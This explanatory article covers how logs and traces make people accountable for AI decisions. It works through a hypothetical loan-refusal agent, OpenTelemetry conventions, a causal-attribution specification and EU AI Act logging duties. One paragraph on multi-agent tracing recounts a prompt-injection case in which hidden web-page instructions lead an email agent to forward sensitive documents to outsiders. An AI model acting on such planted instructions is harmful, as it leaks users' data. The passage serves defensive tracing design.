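# Recording AI behaviour so that people can be held to account for AI decisions

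## Why accountability for AI decisions depends on records

Record-keeping for AI accountability means keeping evidence of what an AI system did, and of how people built and used it, so that someone can later establish why it behaved as it did and who is accountable for it. It matters most for consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's money, work, health, liberty, safety or rights. Some of these systems only produce a score or text. Others are agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as search, databases or code.

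Most of the ideas behind recording AI behaviour are older than current AI systems. Scholars of government worked out what it means to hold an official to account, control engineers worked out when an observer can infer a machine's internal state from outside, and by the 1990s philosophers of computing were worried that software made it hard to assign blame. Together, these ideas support the claim that rules making people answer for AI decisions work only where somebody recorded evidence of the AI's behaviour.

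In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a lender for a loan. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Another company, the developer, built the system, which is an agent. The agent reads her application, retrieves her credit file, calls a tool that calculates whether she can afford the repayments, and recommends refusal. A loan officer, who is the agent's user in the everyday sense, looks at the recommendation and confirms it. The applicant is the affected person, although she never used the system and may not know that the lender did.

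### What holding someone to account involves

"Accountability" began as a bookkeeping word. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens traces it to the reign of William I, who in 1085 required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed. In modern politics the word often means little more than good conduct, which Bovens thought made it much less useful for analysis. He defined accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, auditor, journalist or boss. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

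Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. For a similar reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. A forum can use published documents, but it may never read them or ask questions.

He was writing about European officials. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, in *Accountability Capture* (2025), are among the researchers who have applied his model to AI. They treat organisations as the actors and records as the material from which those organisations build their accounts. In the loan case, the lender is an actor, and the regulator, a court and the applicant herself are possible forums. The developer is also an actor, answerable to the regulator and to the lender as its customer. The agent is not an actor, whatever view one takes of machine agency, because a fine or dismissal would mean nothing to it.

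Without records, the regulator cannot reliably establish why the lender refused the applicant. When she complains three months later and the regulator asks for the reason, the officer remembers only that the recommendation was negative. The lender's staff can still go through her file, find something that would have justified a refusal, and offer that as the reason. The regulator can ask whether the affordability tool used the right income figure, but it has nothing to check the answer against and so has little basis for judgement. The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, counts establishing facts and assigning causality among the things accountability involves, and a plausible story does neither. Any consequences fall on whoever was closest to the decision, probably the officer, or on nobody.

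Sceptics of record-keeping most underestimate the problem of reconstructed explanations, because these look like success from the outside. A regulator may get an answer from a lender that has nothing to do with what happened.

According to Kroll (2020) in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, holding an actor accountable for an outcome requires that the actor caused it or is morally to blame for it. If the information that reaches the forum does not establish this link to the outcome, the forum will struggle to hold the actor accountable.

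### Why computers make it harder

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) later revisited. All four appear in the loan case.

- **Many hands.** The refusal came out of work by the developer's engineers, the credit bureau, whoever supplied the affordability tool, the lender's staff who configured the agent, and the officer.
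- **Bugs.** Developers can shrug off an error on the ground that all software has errors.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** "The system declined you" puts the blame on a thing that cannot carry it.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own software and profit from it while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

Records help much more with some of these barriers than with others. Bovens considers judging each person on their actual contribution the most morally adequate approach, and that requires evidence of who contributed what. The excuse about bugs is weaker if the developer's own files show that it had seen the same error before. Scapegoating is harder once a forum can see which people chose the agent, set its limits and approved its use. But if a contract or statute lets a vendor avoid liability for harm, even perfect evidence of the vendor's fault changes little, because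 only law can remove that barrier.

Kroll's main example of what good evidence can show is the first Ariane 5 launch, in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after liftoff, a software routine that no longer had any use tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format that was too small for it. The routine crashed on the standby computer and almost at once on the active one, which was running the same computation. The guidance software treated the resulting bad data as a real deviation and swung the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself, causing direct losses of about $370 million.

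An inquiry board worked all of this out. It recommended spreading responsibility across several functions in the launcher's development, design and implementation. Kroll lists programmers, designers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers, and writes that many of these functions could have exposed the failure ahead of time. In the end nobody held any one person or part of the development team directly responsible. So the evidence disposed of the bug as an excuse, and the many hands remained. (Kroll doubts that this was necessarily a failure of accountability. The European Space Agency clearly was responsible, and the episode changed how engineers worked.)

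AI adds a difficulty that the Ariane engineers did not have. Engineers usually choose a rule in advance, build the system to follow it, and check that it does. People tend to use AI when nobody can write the rule down, and let the system derive one from data. Kroll points out that such a rule does not get even the basic checks that a deliberately written one would. If nobody ever wrote down the agent's rule for refusing applicants, the lender cannot publish or inspect it, so accountability depends much more on evidence of what the agent did in particular cases. This seems the best reason for treating AI differently from older software here.

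Kroll uses the term traceability for what a forum needs. *Outlining Traceability* (2021), his later paper on the principle, calls for records of how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, linked so that they explain why it behaves as it does. A log, a time-stamped record of events, might show that the agent called the affordability tool and then recommended refusal. Traceability would also cover why the lender set its affordability limit where it did, who approved the agent for this kind of loan, and what the developer tested beforehand. The paper finds gaps between these requirements and the tools practitioners have.

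How much a lender needs to record depends on what it has to answer for, a point Kroll illustrates with credit scoring. The question may be whether a score reflects the borrower's risk of default, whether it works properly when real loan officers and applicants use it, or whether the pattern of lending discriminates against some groups. From a complete record of one refusal, a regulator could answer much of the question about the score but learn almost nothing about discrimination, which shows up only across many applicants.

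Even complete records cannot show whether a decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, distinguishes how things relate from whether the evidence justified a step. Records can connect the refusal to the affordability result, and the result to an income figure, but the forum must judge whether that result was a good enough reason to refuse this applicant.

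### Observability

How much anyone can reconstruct depends on a property that engineers call observability. The term comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman gave it an exact meaning around 1960. Suppose that the internal state of a machine is a list of $n$ numbers, $x(t)$, which observers cannot see directly. They see only an output, $y(t)$. In the simplest case

$$\dot{x}(t) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t),$$

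where the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes over time and $C$ describes which parts of it reach the output. The system is observable if watching $y$ for a while is enough to work out $x$ uniquely. For a system of this kind there is a simple test:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix} = n.$$

The rank is the number of independent facts about the state that an observer can work out from the output and its successive rates of change. If the rank is $n$, the observer can determine the entire state.

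The state of a trolley rolling along a track at constant speed consists of its position and velocity. If a sensor measures position, an observer can also work out the velocity from how fast the position changes, and the rank is 2. If the sensor measures only velocity, the rank is 1, and the observer can never learn where the trolley is, no matter how long the sensor records. The choice of what to measure determines in advance which questions anyone can answer.

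Software engineers borrowed the term "observability" from control theory and use it more loosely, to mean how well people can understand what happened inside a program from the data it emits. These data are measurements over time, logs, and traces, which are linked log entries that show the steps of one task in order. Control theory has a mathematical test for observability, called the rank test, but nobody has an equivalent for an AI system such as a lending agent. For AI systems, the useful meaning is how far people can work out what happened inside from the system's outputs and records.

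The analogy with Kalman breaks down, though, because making sense of a neural network's state can easily be harder than obtaining it. A developer that runs its own network can, in principle, copy out every number inside it, so that nothing is hidden in Kalman's sense, but it may still have no idea why the network produced a given answer. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, describes neuron activations in its founding statement as megabytes of arbitrary numbers.

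People also confuse observability with transparency, explainability and monitoring. Transparency means disclosing information to someone. A lender could keep detailed records without showing them to anyone, or publish an AI policy without keeping any records. Explainability concerns whether people can get an understandable account of why a system produced an output, but that account can be clear and still be false. Monitoring means tracking measures chosen in advance. It would alert the lender if refusals doubled overnight, but it would not show why a particular applicant was refused. To find that out, the lender needs records detailed enough to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the agent went into service.

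### The argument from both sides

The case for records rests on the needs of the people who build AI systems together with the needs of the people who use them or live with their decisions. Its parts come from different writers, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A forum can hold an actor to account for a decision only if it can establish what caused the decision and how the actor's conduct contributed.
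2. Developers need to know the causes of a system's behaviour in order to repair it and to answer for it.
3. Users need to know what an output rested on in order to decide when to rely on it, and affected people need to know in order to contest it.
4. Knowledge that only one side holds cannot do the other side's work.
5. For AI systems, much of the evidence of causes disappears unless someone records it at the time.
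6. So accountability for AI decisions requires records from the time of the decision, in forms that both sides can use.

The developer's need is the least controversial. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) observes that computer scientists have long pursued something close to accountability under names like fault localization and error tracing. A reader who tried Transluce's tools described a small example under the company's launch announcement. A Llama model (one of Meta's openly downloadable models) had answered that the word "berry" contains no letter r. The reader looked at which neurons were active and found clusters to do with currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer. This is only one anecdote, but nobody would have guessed that cause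 from the wrong answer alone. A developer that cannot find the cause of a bad refusal also cannot tell the lender how many other applicants it affected.

The loan officer needs to know when to trust the agent. Even if the agent is right in the great majority of cases, the officer can't tell from that whether it is right about a particular application. If the officer can see that the income figure came from one payslip out of three, they can check it, and confirming the recommendation becomes an actual decision.

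Telling the applicant the reason for the decision is fair to her and helps find errors. She needs the reason to contest the decision, because a low income and an unpaid debt call for different evidence in reply. She also knows things that nobody else in the chain knows. If the credit file contains a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, she would see the mistake at once, while the agent, the officer and the developer could all study the file without noticing it.

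It would be hard for one side to find out the causes alone and pass on its conclusions, partly because each side holds different evidence. The developer has the model, its training history and its test results, while the lender has the credit file, the agent's instructions and the record of what the officer clicked. *Decision Provenance* (2018) describes the general case, in which systems are built from components that different organisations manage. It proposes recording how data flows between these components, because otherwise the dependencies may not be visible to anybody. It lists benefits for designers, operators, auditors and regulators as well as end users.

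Transluce argues that companies building AI systems cannot be the primary judges of those systems' safety, because their commercial priorities conflict with the task, and that outside evaluators need access to the tools for checking. Transluce builds such tools, so it has its own reasons to say they are needed, and it is writing about public oversight of powerful models rather than loan refusals. But its argument also applies to a lender that investigates its own refusal and reports that all was well, because the applicant is then being asked to take the word of the party she is complaining about.

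Even an honest party would have to adapt its account to its audience, because the applicant can't use a map of neuron clusters and the letter that suits her wouldn't help an engineer. Chappidi and colleagues therefore treat the right information as dependent on the relationship, and say it has to be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the particular forum.

Accountability depends on records made at the time of the decision, because an investigator may not be able to reproduce the decision by running the agent again a year later. By then the developer may have replaced the model, the bureau will have updated the credit file, and someone at the lender may have edited the instructions. Many models also pick their outputs partly at random, so the same input can produce a different result. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in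 Large Language Models*, say that after an error organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release.

They illustrate this with an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was serving that channel, which prompt templates and settings were active, who had approved the deployment and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many current deployments, they write, these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A patient investigator might piece some of that evidence together, but the bank has no reliable way to match it to one conversation on one day.

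### Two objections

Human decision-makers cannot reliably explain their decisions either. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's income when her accent actually influenced him, yet lenders have been more or less accountable without anyone being able to observe their officers' reasoning. On this view, requiring an AI system to give the true causes of its decisions sets a standard that people have never met.

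People's sincere accounts of their own reasons are indeed unreliable, but that is an argument for keeping records. Because of it, institutions that hold people to account also require written reasons, keep files, call other witnesses and compare one decision with the next. An AI system's account of its own reasons deserves at least as much suspicion. A fault in the agent can also affect everyone who applies, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the applicants he handles. It is often practical to record an agent's inputs and tool calls in more detail than anyone could ask of a person, so it is reasonable to expect more evidence about its decisions. The objection does succeed against anyone who wants a complete causal explanation before trusting any AI decision, because forums have always worked with less.

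A lawyer might also object that strict liability seems to make the reasons for an AI agent's decision irrelevant. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault. If lenders or developers were strictly liable for what their agents do, victims would be compensated and companies would have a motive to be careful, without anyone having to understand a neural network.

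Compensation is only part of what people want from accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay overlooks other valuable parts of responsibility, such as answerability. Compensation also doesn't fix the agent. Even strict liability requires proof that the product caused the harm, and if a developer, a bureau and a lender all contributed to the decision, they will want to know which of them should bear the cost.

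The objection still holds for some harms. If a delivery robot runs over someone's foot, the injury is obvious, and a court may be able to award damages without much interest in what the robot's software was computing. A refused loan is different because the refusal may be proper. The lender may have refused the applicant because she could not afford the repayments, because of someone else's debt, or because of her ethnicity. She is denied the same money in each case, but the reason determines whether anyone wronged her.

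## Choosing what to record and capturing it

A lender has to decide what to record about its AI agent long before anyone disputes a refusal. If it expects to answer for its decisions, it does better to start with the questions a forum will ask and work out which fields it would need to answer them. Keeping whatever the software already logs is easier, but those logs usually contain plenty about response times and errors and very little about income figures.

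Five questions about the refused loan cover most of what a regulator, a court or the applicant would want to know. What information did the agent have? What did it do? Which versions of the model, the instructions and the tools were running? Under whose authority did the agent act? What did the loan officer do before confirming the refusal?

### When a record is enough

A record suffices for a question if no two histories that answer the question differently leave the same record. A history here means everything that happened in the course of a decision, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If $h$ is a history, $R(h)$ is the record it leaves and $Q(h)$ is the true answer to the question, then for every pair of possible histories

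$$R(h_1) = R(h_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(h_1) = Q(h_2).$$

The velocity sensor on Kalman's trolley fails this test for the question of position, because its readings are the same anywhere on the track.

The test is much better at exposing gaps than at certifying that a record is complete. A record fails if two different histories behind a complaint would leave the same log. An engineer can look for such pairs before the agent goes into service by imagining a future complaint, making up two histories that could explain it, and checking whether the log would differ. Nobody can list every possible history, so a pass is always provisional. The result also depends on which histories count as possible. If somebody could have edited the log, the comparison should include histories in which they did, so records also need protection against tampering.

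For the loan, the five questions lead to fields like these:

| Question | Fields that answer it | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | The application and payslips; the credit file as the bureau returned it; the agent's instructions; anything it had stored from earlier tasks | Lender, credit bureau |
| What did it do? | Every step in order; each tool's name, **the arguments the agent passed to it**, and its result; the recommendation | Lender, developer |
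| Which versions ran? | Versions of the model, instructions, affordability tool and lending limits; the model's settings | Developer, lender, tool supplier |
| Under whose authority? | The agent's identity; its permissions at the time; who approved it for this kind of loan | Lender |
| What did the officer do? | What the screen showed; which documents the officer opened; how long the officer took; any change or stated reason | Lender |

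Suppose the lender records all of this except the arguments in bold, which are the figures the agent passed to the affordability tool. The lender limits an applicant's monthly debt repayments to 30% of her monthly income. The new loan would cost $500 a month. The applicant's three payslips show $2,000, $2,000 and $1,400, because she took unpaid leave, so her average income is $1,800. That makes her limit $540, so she should pass. But her credit file contains a debt of $150 a month that belongs to someone with the same name.

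One possible explanation is that the agent passed the tool the correct average income together with the stranger's debt. Repayments came to $650 against a limit of $540, and the tool returned "fail". Another is that the agent overlooked the debt and passed only the income from the lowest payslip. Repayments then came to $500 against a limit of $420, and the tool also returned "fail". The payslips, credit file, tool call, result and refusal are the same in both cases. An investigator who does both sums will find that both end in refusal.

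If the stranger's debt caused the refusal, the bureau made the mistake and the applicant needs to get her file corrected. If the agent used only one of the three payslips, the lender and the developer need to fix a fault, and other people with uneven pay have probably been wrongly refused too. Recording the missing arguments would have taken a few dozen bytes of storage.

### Capturing one decision

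The software around the agent should do the recording, rather than the agent itself. An agent's own summary of its actions is a model output, and can be wrong in the same ways as its other outputs.

When the application arrives, this software creates a trace identifier, typically a long random number, and attaches it to every step until the officer has confirmed or overturned the recommendation. Each step also gets its own identifier, a start and end time, and a type, such as model call, retrieval, tool call or human action.

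Each step then needs a link to the step that started it and links to the steps whose output it used, which are often different steps. In the loan case, the agent's main program may start every step, so a log with only the starting links would show all the steps under one parent. The link that matters to the applicant is between the affordability calculation and the model call that read her payslips, because that call produced the income figure used in the calculation.

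For every model call, the software records the model version, the settings that control how random the output is, and the version of the instructions. Instructions are easy to neglect because someone can edit them in a minute without anybody treating the edit as a software release. Ojewale and colleagues propose that organisations version their prompts, retrieval indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, so that each change has an author and a time. The lender can store each version of its instructions once and record the version number with every decision.

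When the agent fetches the credit file, the software should save the file as the bureau returned it, along with the time. If the software saves only a pointer to the bureau's database, the bureau may later correct the file, and the pointer will then lead to a version the agent never received. In its guidance on making AI systems observable, Microsoft also recommends recording where each part of the model's input came from and how far the system should trust it. The model receives both the bureau's credit file and the applicant's covering letter as text, but an investigator will want to know which was which.

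Stored memory needs similar care. Some agents keep notes between tasks, and a note from somebody else's application ("payslips from this employer are unreliable") could affect this one. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists documented memory updates among the requirements for agent accountability, along with traceable tool use, versioned policies and ways for people to override the agent.

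The record should contain the arguments and result of every tool call, including failed attempts. An agent may react to an error message by changing the figures and trying again, and a log of only successful calls would not show this.

People tend to leave permissions out of the record because a permission is a setting rather than an event. Microsoft recommends logging which permissions were in effect. Suppose someone at the lender had given the agent write access to the field where officers confirm refusals. A confirmation could then have come from the officer or the agent. Unless the record shows who could write to that field and which account did, nobody can tell whether a person reviewed the application.

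Besides the confirmation itself, the record of the officer's review should include what the screen displayed, whether the officer opened the payslips, how long the application stayed open and whether the officer changed anything. Three hundred confirmations in a row, each after six seconds, would be good evidence that the review was a formality, though a single one proves little because the case may have been simple. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hospital, where an AI assistant drafts visit notes and the safety team later finds that patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up. To work out whether the assistant contributed, the team needs to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts with minimal edits.

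Some of the decisions that matter were made months before the applicant applied. Someone approved the agent for this kind of loan, perhaps on condition that it handled only small amounts, and someone may have waived a test to meet a launch date. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers recorded in the same trail as the technical events, with their reasons and conditions. The trace for one refusal only needs to refer to the approval in force that day.

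### What standard tools record by default

Most companies will not write this software from scratch. The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common formats for logs, measurements and traces. Its conventions for generative AI set out field names for model calls, retrievals, tool calls and agent runs, and each step appears in the trace as a "span". The database company Greptime (2026) shows how to set this up in a Python program with one line of code.

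OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* classes instructions, inputs and outputs as sensitive and often large, and says recording tools should leave them out unless the user opts in. Tool arguments, tool results, search queries and retrieved documents are also opt-in. A default trace is mostly limited to the name of the operation, the provider and model, the settings, the number of input and output tokens (words or pieces of words), the name of any tool, and the type of any error.

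So a default trace of the refusal might show that the agent called the affordability tool at 10:42 and that the call took 0.3 seconds and returned no error. Because the trace would not contain the income figure, the stranger's debt and the single payslip would remain equally good explanations, as would almost anything else that could have happened during the call.

Leaving the content out by default is sensible when engineers want to find out why a service is slow, because recording it would copy payslips and credit files into a monitoring system that many employees can open. But it is a bad default for consequential decisions. The lender should follow OpenTelemetry's recommendation for production systems with sensitive data, which is to put the content in separate storage with its own access controls and record a reference to it on the span.

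Several of the finer points in the conventions would also matter in a dispute:

- The model that a program requests and the model that answers have separate fields, since they may differ. The provider field can be wrong too, because several companies offer models through the same interface.
- Using the same seed, a number that controls a model's random choices, only makes the same answer more likely.
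- An entry for a retrieved document should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score. That leaves the lender with a pointer to the credit file unless it saves the file as well.
- Automatic recording may miss tools that run in a company's own code, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those by hand. If the lender runs the affordability calculator itself, it could easily be one of them.

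OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation it belongs to. The officer works in the lender's own case-handling software, so the lender itself will have to connect the records of the officer's actions to the trace.

OpenTelemetry marks all of this as "Development", meaning it may still change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, the generative AI conventions now have their own repository and the project no longer maintains the older pages. The vendor TrueFoundry describes the new repository as still in development, with content capture still opt-in. Someone may need to read these records years from now, so it would be wise to store the version of the conventions along with them.

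### When several agents or companies share a task

The records in a trace stay linked only if every participant passes the identifier on. When the agent hands work to another agent or another company, the receiving software may start a new trace with a new identifier, keep its own logs and delete them on its own schedule.

In an example from Microsoft, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The page it finds contains hidden instructions, the research agent passes them back as trusted input, and the email agent forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. No step produces an error, so the usual measures of system health look normal. To reconstruct the leak, an investigator needs to know what the research agent retrieved and where that text went next. Microsoft recommends keeping the same conversation identifier for as long as the system's memory lasts, because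 harm can build up over many exchanges that each look innocent.

In the loan case, suppose an outside company runs the affordability tool. It receives an income and a debt figure but no name, so its log holds thousands of anonymous calculations. If the lender makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, a request arrives every 2.9 seconds on average. Matching the two companies' records by time could therefore link an applicant to somebody else's calculation if their clocks differ by a few seconds. The records can be matched exactly if the lender sends its trace identifier with each request and the tool company stores it. Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers and event formats of this kind because no single organisation controls everything that goes into such a system.

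It can also be hard to record which agent acted. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls each handover between agents a potential accountability gap. Two protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent-to-Agent, which Google published in April 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. Under Agent-to-Agent, each agent publishes a card listing its abilities and authentication requirements, which other agents use to decide whether and how to delegate a task to it. The paper objects that these delegations carry real access rights and cross company boundaries, yet lack accountability arrangements that anyone can verify cryptographically. It is a practitioners' paper that promotes its own framework, but the gap is easy to find in ordinary systems. If all of a lender's agents log in to the credit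 bureau through one shared account, the bureau's log looks the same whether the lending agent or a marketing agent requested the applicant's file.

Each agent should have its own identity, and each request should identify both the agent and the person or department it is acting for. When one agent delegates to another, the record should also show the task and the permissions that went with it.

### Recording enough to replay a decision

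Even a good trace may not show which step caused the refusal. Ajay Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works out what a company would have to record for someone to establish that afterwards. His specification has four levels, each including the one before:

- **L0** is documentation plus logs in whatever detail the developer chooses.
- **L1** lets someone recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order.
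- **L2** lets someone replay the decision with one step changed, while the rest of the run keeps its original random choices.
- **L3** lets someone defend a conclusion about causes against a hostile reader, including how uncertain it is.

Twelve requirements lead from L0 to L3. Mahale includes a requirement only if some calculation about causes would fail without it.

| Purpose | Requirement | Cost, in Mahale's view |
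|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the run (L1) | R1: a run identifier, step numbers, and the step whose output each step used | Cheap |
| | R2: the type of each step | Cheap |
| | R3: each step's inputs and outputs, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them with the content retrievable | Grows with volume |
| | R4: a fixed, versioned rule that produces the final outcome without calling a model | Cheap |
| Replay it (L2) | R5: the key behind each random choice | Free at design time, impossible to add later |
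| | R6: the probabilities from which the model chose | Expensive |
| | R7: versions of the model, software and hardware | Cheap |
| | R8: whether each tool has side effects | Cheap |
| | R9: the outside data each tool read, and when | Grows with volume |
| Contest the result (L3) | R10: keeping run records as long as the system's documentation | A matter of policy |
| | R11: one party accountable for the whole run, or a shared key and a list of who holds which part | A matter of policy, and beyond one company's control |
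| | R12: whether each effect pushed for or against the outcome, and how often a ratio of effects had no meaning | Cheap |

R5 is the least obvious requirement and, according to Mahale, the most important to adopt early. A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, partly at random. Suppose an investigator replays the refusal with the correct income and this time the agent recommends approval. The income may have made the difference, or the later random choices may have come out differently. To rule out chance, the replay has to reuse the original random numbers. That works if each number is derived from a key made up of the run, the step and the repetition number. If the numbers instead come from a generator that advances with every use, one extra token early in the replay means that every later token gets a different random number. Nobody can add the keys afterwards, because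 the original run's numbers weren't derived from them. If the lender uses the model over the internet, it can't meet R5 alone, because the random choices happen on the developer's servers.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with its randomness turned down. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at the setting that is supposed to give the same answer every time. The model gave 80 different answers, because changes in server load affected the arithmetic. R7 is partly meant to let an investigator separate such effects from the agent's behaviour.

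R8 protects people from harm caused by replaying a decision. Running an affordability calculation again is harmless, but sending another refusal letter could harm the applicant, and in some countries another credit search would leave a mark on their file. A replay system must therefore be able to identify the tools it must not run.

Mahale writes that most monitoring systems already deliver L1. They may be capable of it, but a default OpenTelemetry installation does not record inputs and outputs, so it fails R3. Many companies that believe they are at L1 are probably still at L0.

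The requirements also leave out the loan officer. Mahale's list of step types covers model calls, tool calls, retrievals, memory and branches in the program, but not human decisions, and none of the twelve requirements mentions permissions. The omission of human decisions follows from his purpose, because they can't be rerun the way a program can. But a lender could satisfy all of L3 and still be unable to show whether anyone read the file before confirming the refusal.

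All of this comes from a single-author preprint, a draft of September 2026. Nobody has tested its specification in deployment, and no company has tried to comply with it. Mahale claims only that a conforming record makes it possible to work out causes, not that the answers will be accurate. His argument for R5 still seems sound, because it follows from how sampling works, but the costs are much more open to doubt because he reasoned them out rather than measuring them.

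Researchers, companies and government institutes drew up a broader and less exact standard at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, as part of a consensus on AI safety that includes ten principles for managing agents. The auditability principle says authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a run and afterwards. The developer should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer should adapt the logging to its circumstances, protect the logs and monitor them for problems. Another principle, on identity, covers the agent's authorisation and on whose behalf it acted, which Mahale's requirements do not.

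The Singapore principle also calls for recording the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decision. Software can save the reasoning that a model writes out, but that text may not reflect what influenced the model. Mahale's approach is to record enough to test that influence by experiment. A developer who logged everything on the Singapore list could still be unable to repeat a run, because the list does not include the random choices made during the run.

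The two also differ on shared tasks. Under the Singapore principle, whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents must keep their records consistent, which works when one company coordinates everything. In the loan case, the lender, the bureau and the tool supplier each run their own systems, so R11's shared key and list of who holds what fit better.

### What it costs to keep everything

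Suppose the lender makes 10,000 decisions a day and each full record takes up 200 KB, enough for roughly 30,000 words of plain text. The records would total 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year, which would fit on one ordinary disk. Storing 6 MB of scanned payslips per application would add 60 GB a day, or about 22 TB a year, which is still manageable for a lender of that size.

R6, which calls for recording token probabilities, needs far more storage than the other requirements. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 probabilities each time it chooses one. At two bytes per probability, that is 200 KB per token, as much as the whole record of a decision in the example. A recommendation of 500 tokens would need 100 MB, and 10,000 recommendations a day would need 1 TB. Mahale would accept a suitable summary of the probabilities, and expects R6 to be the requirement that companies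 negotiate to remove. Without R6, an investigator can still estimate causes, but with wider margins of error.

For everything else in the two tables, the price of storage is a poor reason not to keep records. It costs more to hold so much sensitive information securely, control who can read it, delete it on time, and have someone check that the recording still works after each software update.

Engineers often save storage by keeping traces for a random fraction of requests. A 1% sample would give the lender 100 full records a day, or 36,500 a year. If the agent refuses about three applicants in ten, that is enough to estimate the yearly refusal rate to within about half a percentage point. But a contested decision has a 99% chance of having no full record, and if twenty applicants complain, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none of them. A decision outside the sample leaves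 no full record, whatever happened, so it fails the sufficiency test for every question that depends on details only a full record would hold.

If three applicants in ten are refused, keeping full records only for refusals would cut the volume to 0.6 GB a day. But this would miss people harmed by an approval, such as a customer whom a chatbot steers into a mortgage she can't afford. A regulator who suspects discrimination would also have no full records of approved applicants to compare with those of refused ones.

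The lender can discard 99% of its performance data and still keep a full record of every credit decision, including the two figures that the agent passed to the affordability tool. This is possible because, under the OpenTelemetry conventions, a company can send content to separate storage whether or not the trace is sampled.

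## Meeting legal duties to keep and delete records

Some laws set a minimum time for which the lender must keep records about a decision, but data protection law requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. A court can also stop the lender from deleting records altogether. Most of these rules are much clearer about how long to keep a record than about what should be in it.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

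Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing whether an individual is creditworthy, so the loan agent is almost certainly high-risk.

Article 12 contains the logging duty. In the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act, the text requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

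- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have substantially modified it;
- helping the developer to monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer to monitor it in use.

Only remote biometric identification systems, such as camera systems that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist, have a legal minimum for what their logs must contain. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. No similar list requires the log of a loan refusal to identify the loan officer.

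Mahale infers that a developer could meet all three purposes and still be unable to say which retrieval or tool call decided a contested case. The purposes concern how the whole system performs, and a monthly refusal rate may be enough to monitor that. But he may be reading the first purpose too narrowly. An agent that overlooks payslips is arguably a risk to the fundamental rights of people with uneven pay, and nobody could identify that risk from a log that omits the income figure. A regulator could reasonably argue that Article 12 already covers the figures passed to the affordability tool, but a developer could just as reasonably reply that it was never told this.

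The wording also leaves a gap, because a system can "technically allow" recording while the recording is switched off. Standard tracing tools that leave out content unless someone opts in might satisfy that first sentence as written.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override them. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep, so a bank may have to check that law for its retention period.

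Under Article 21(2), an authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain the logs from the developer, again only if the developer controls them. If the agent runs on the lender's servers, the developer may have nothing to hand over. Mahale points out that the authority has a right to see the logs, but the developer chose how detailed they are.

Article 18, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to keep technical documentation, which describes how the agent works in general, for ten years after the system goes on the market. By Mahale's count, that is twenty times the minimum for records of what the agent actually did. An investigator in year three could therefore have a detailed diagram of the pipeline but no evidence about the applicant.

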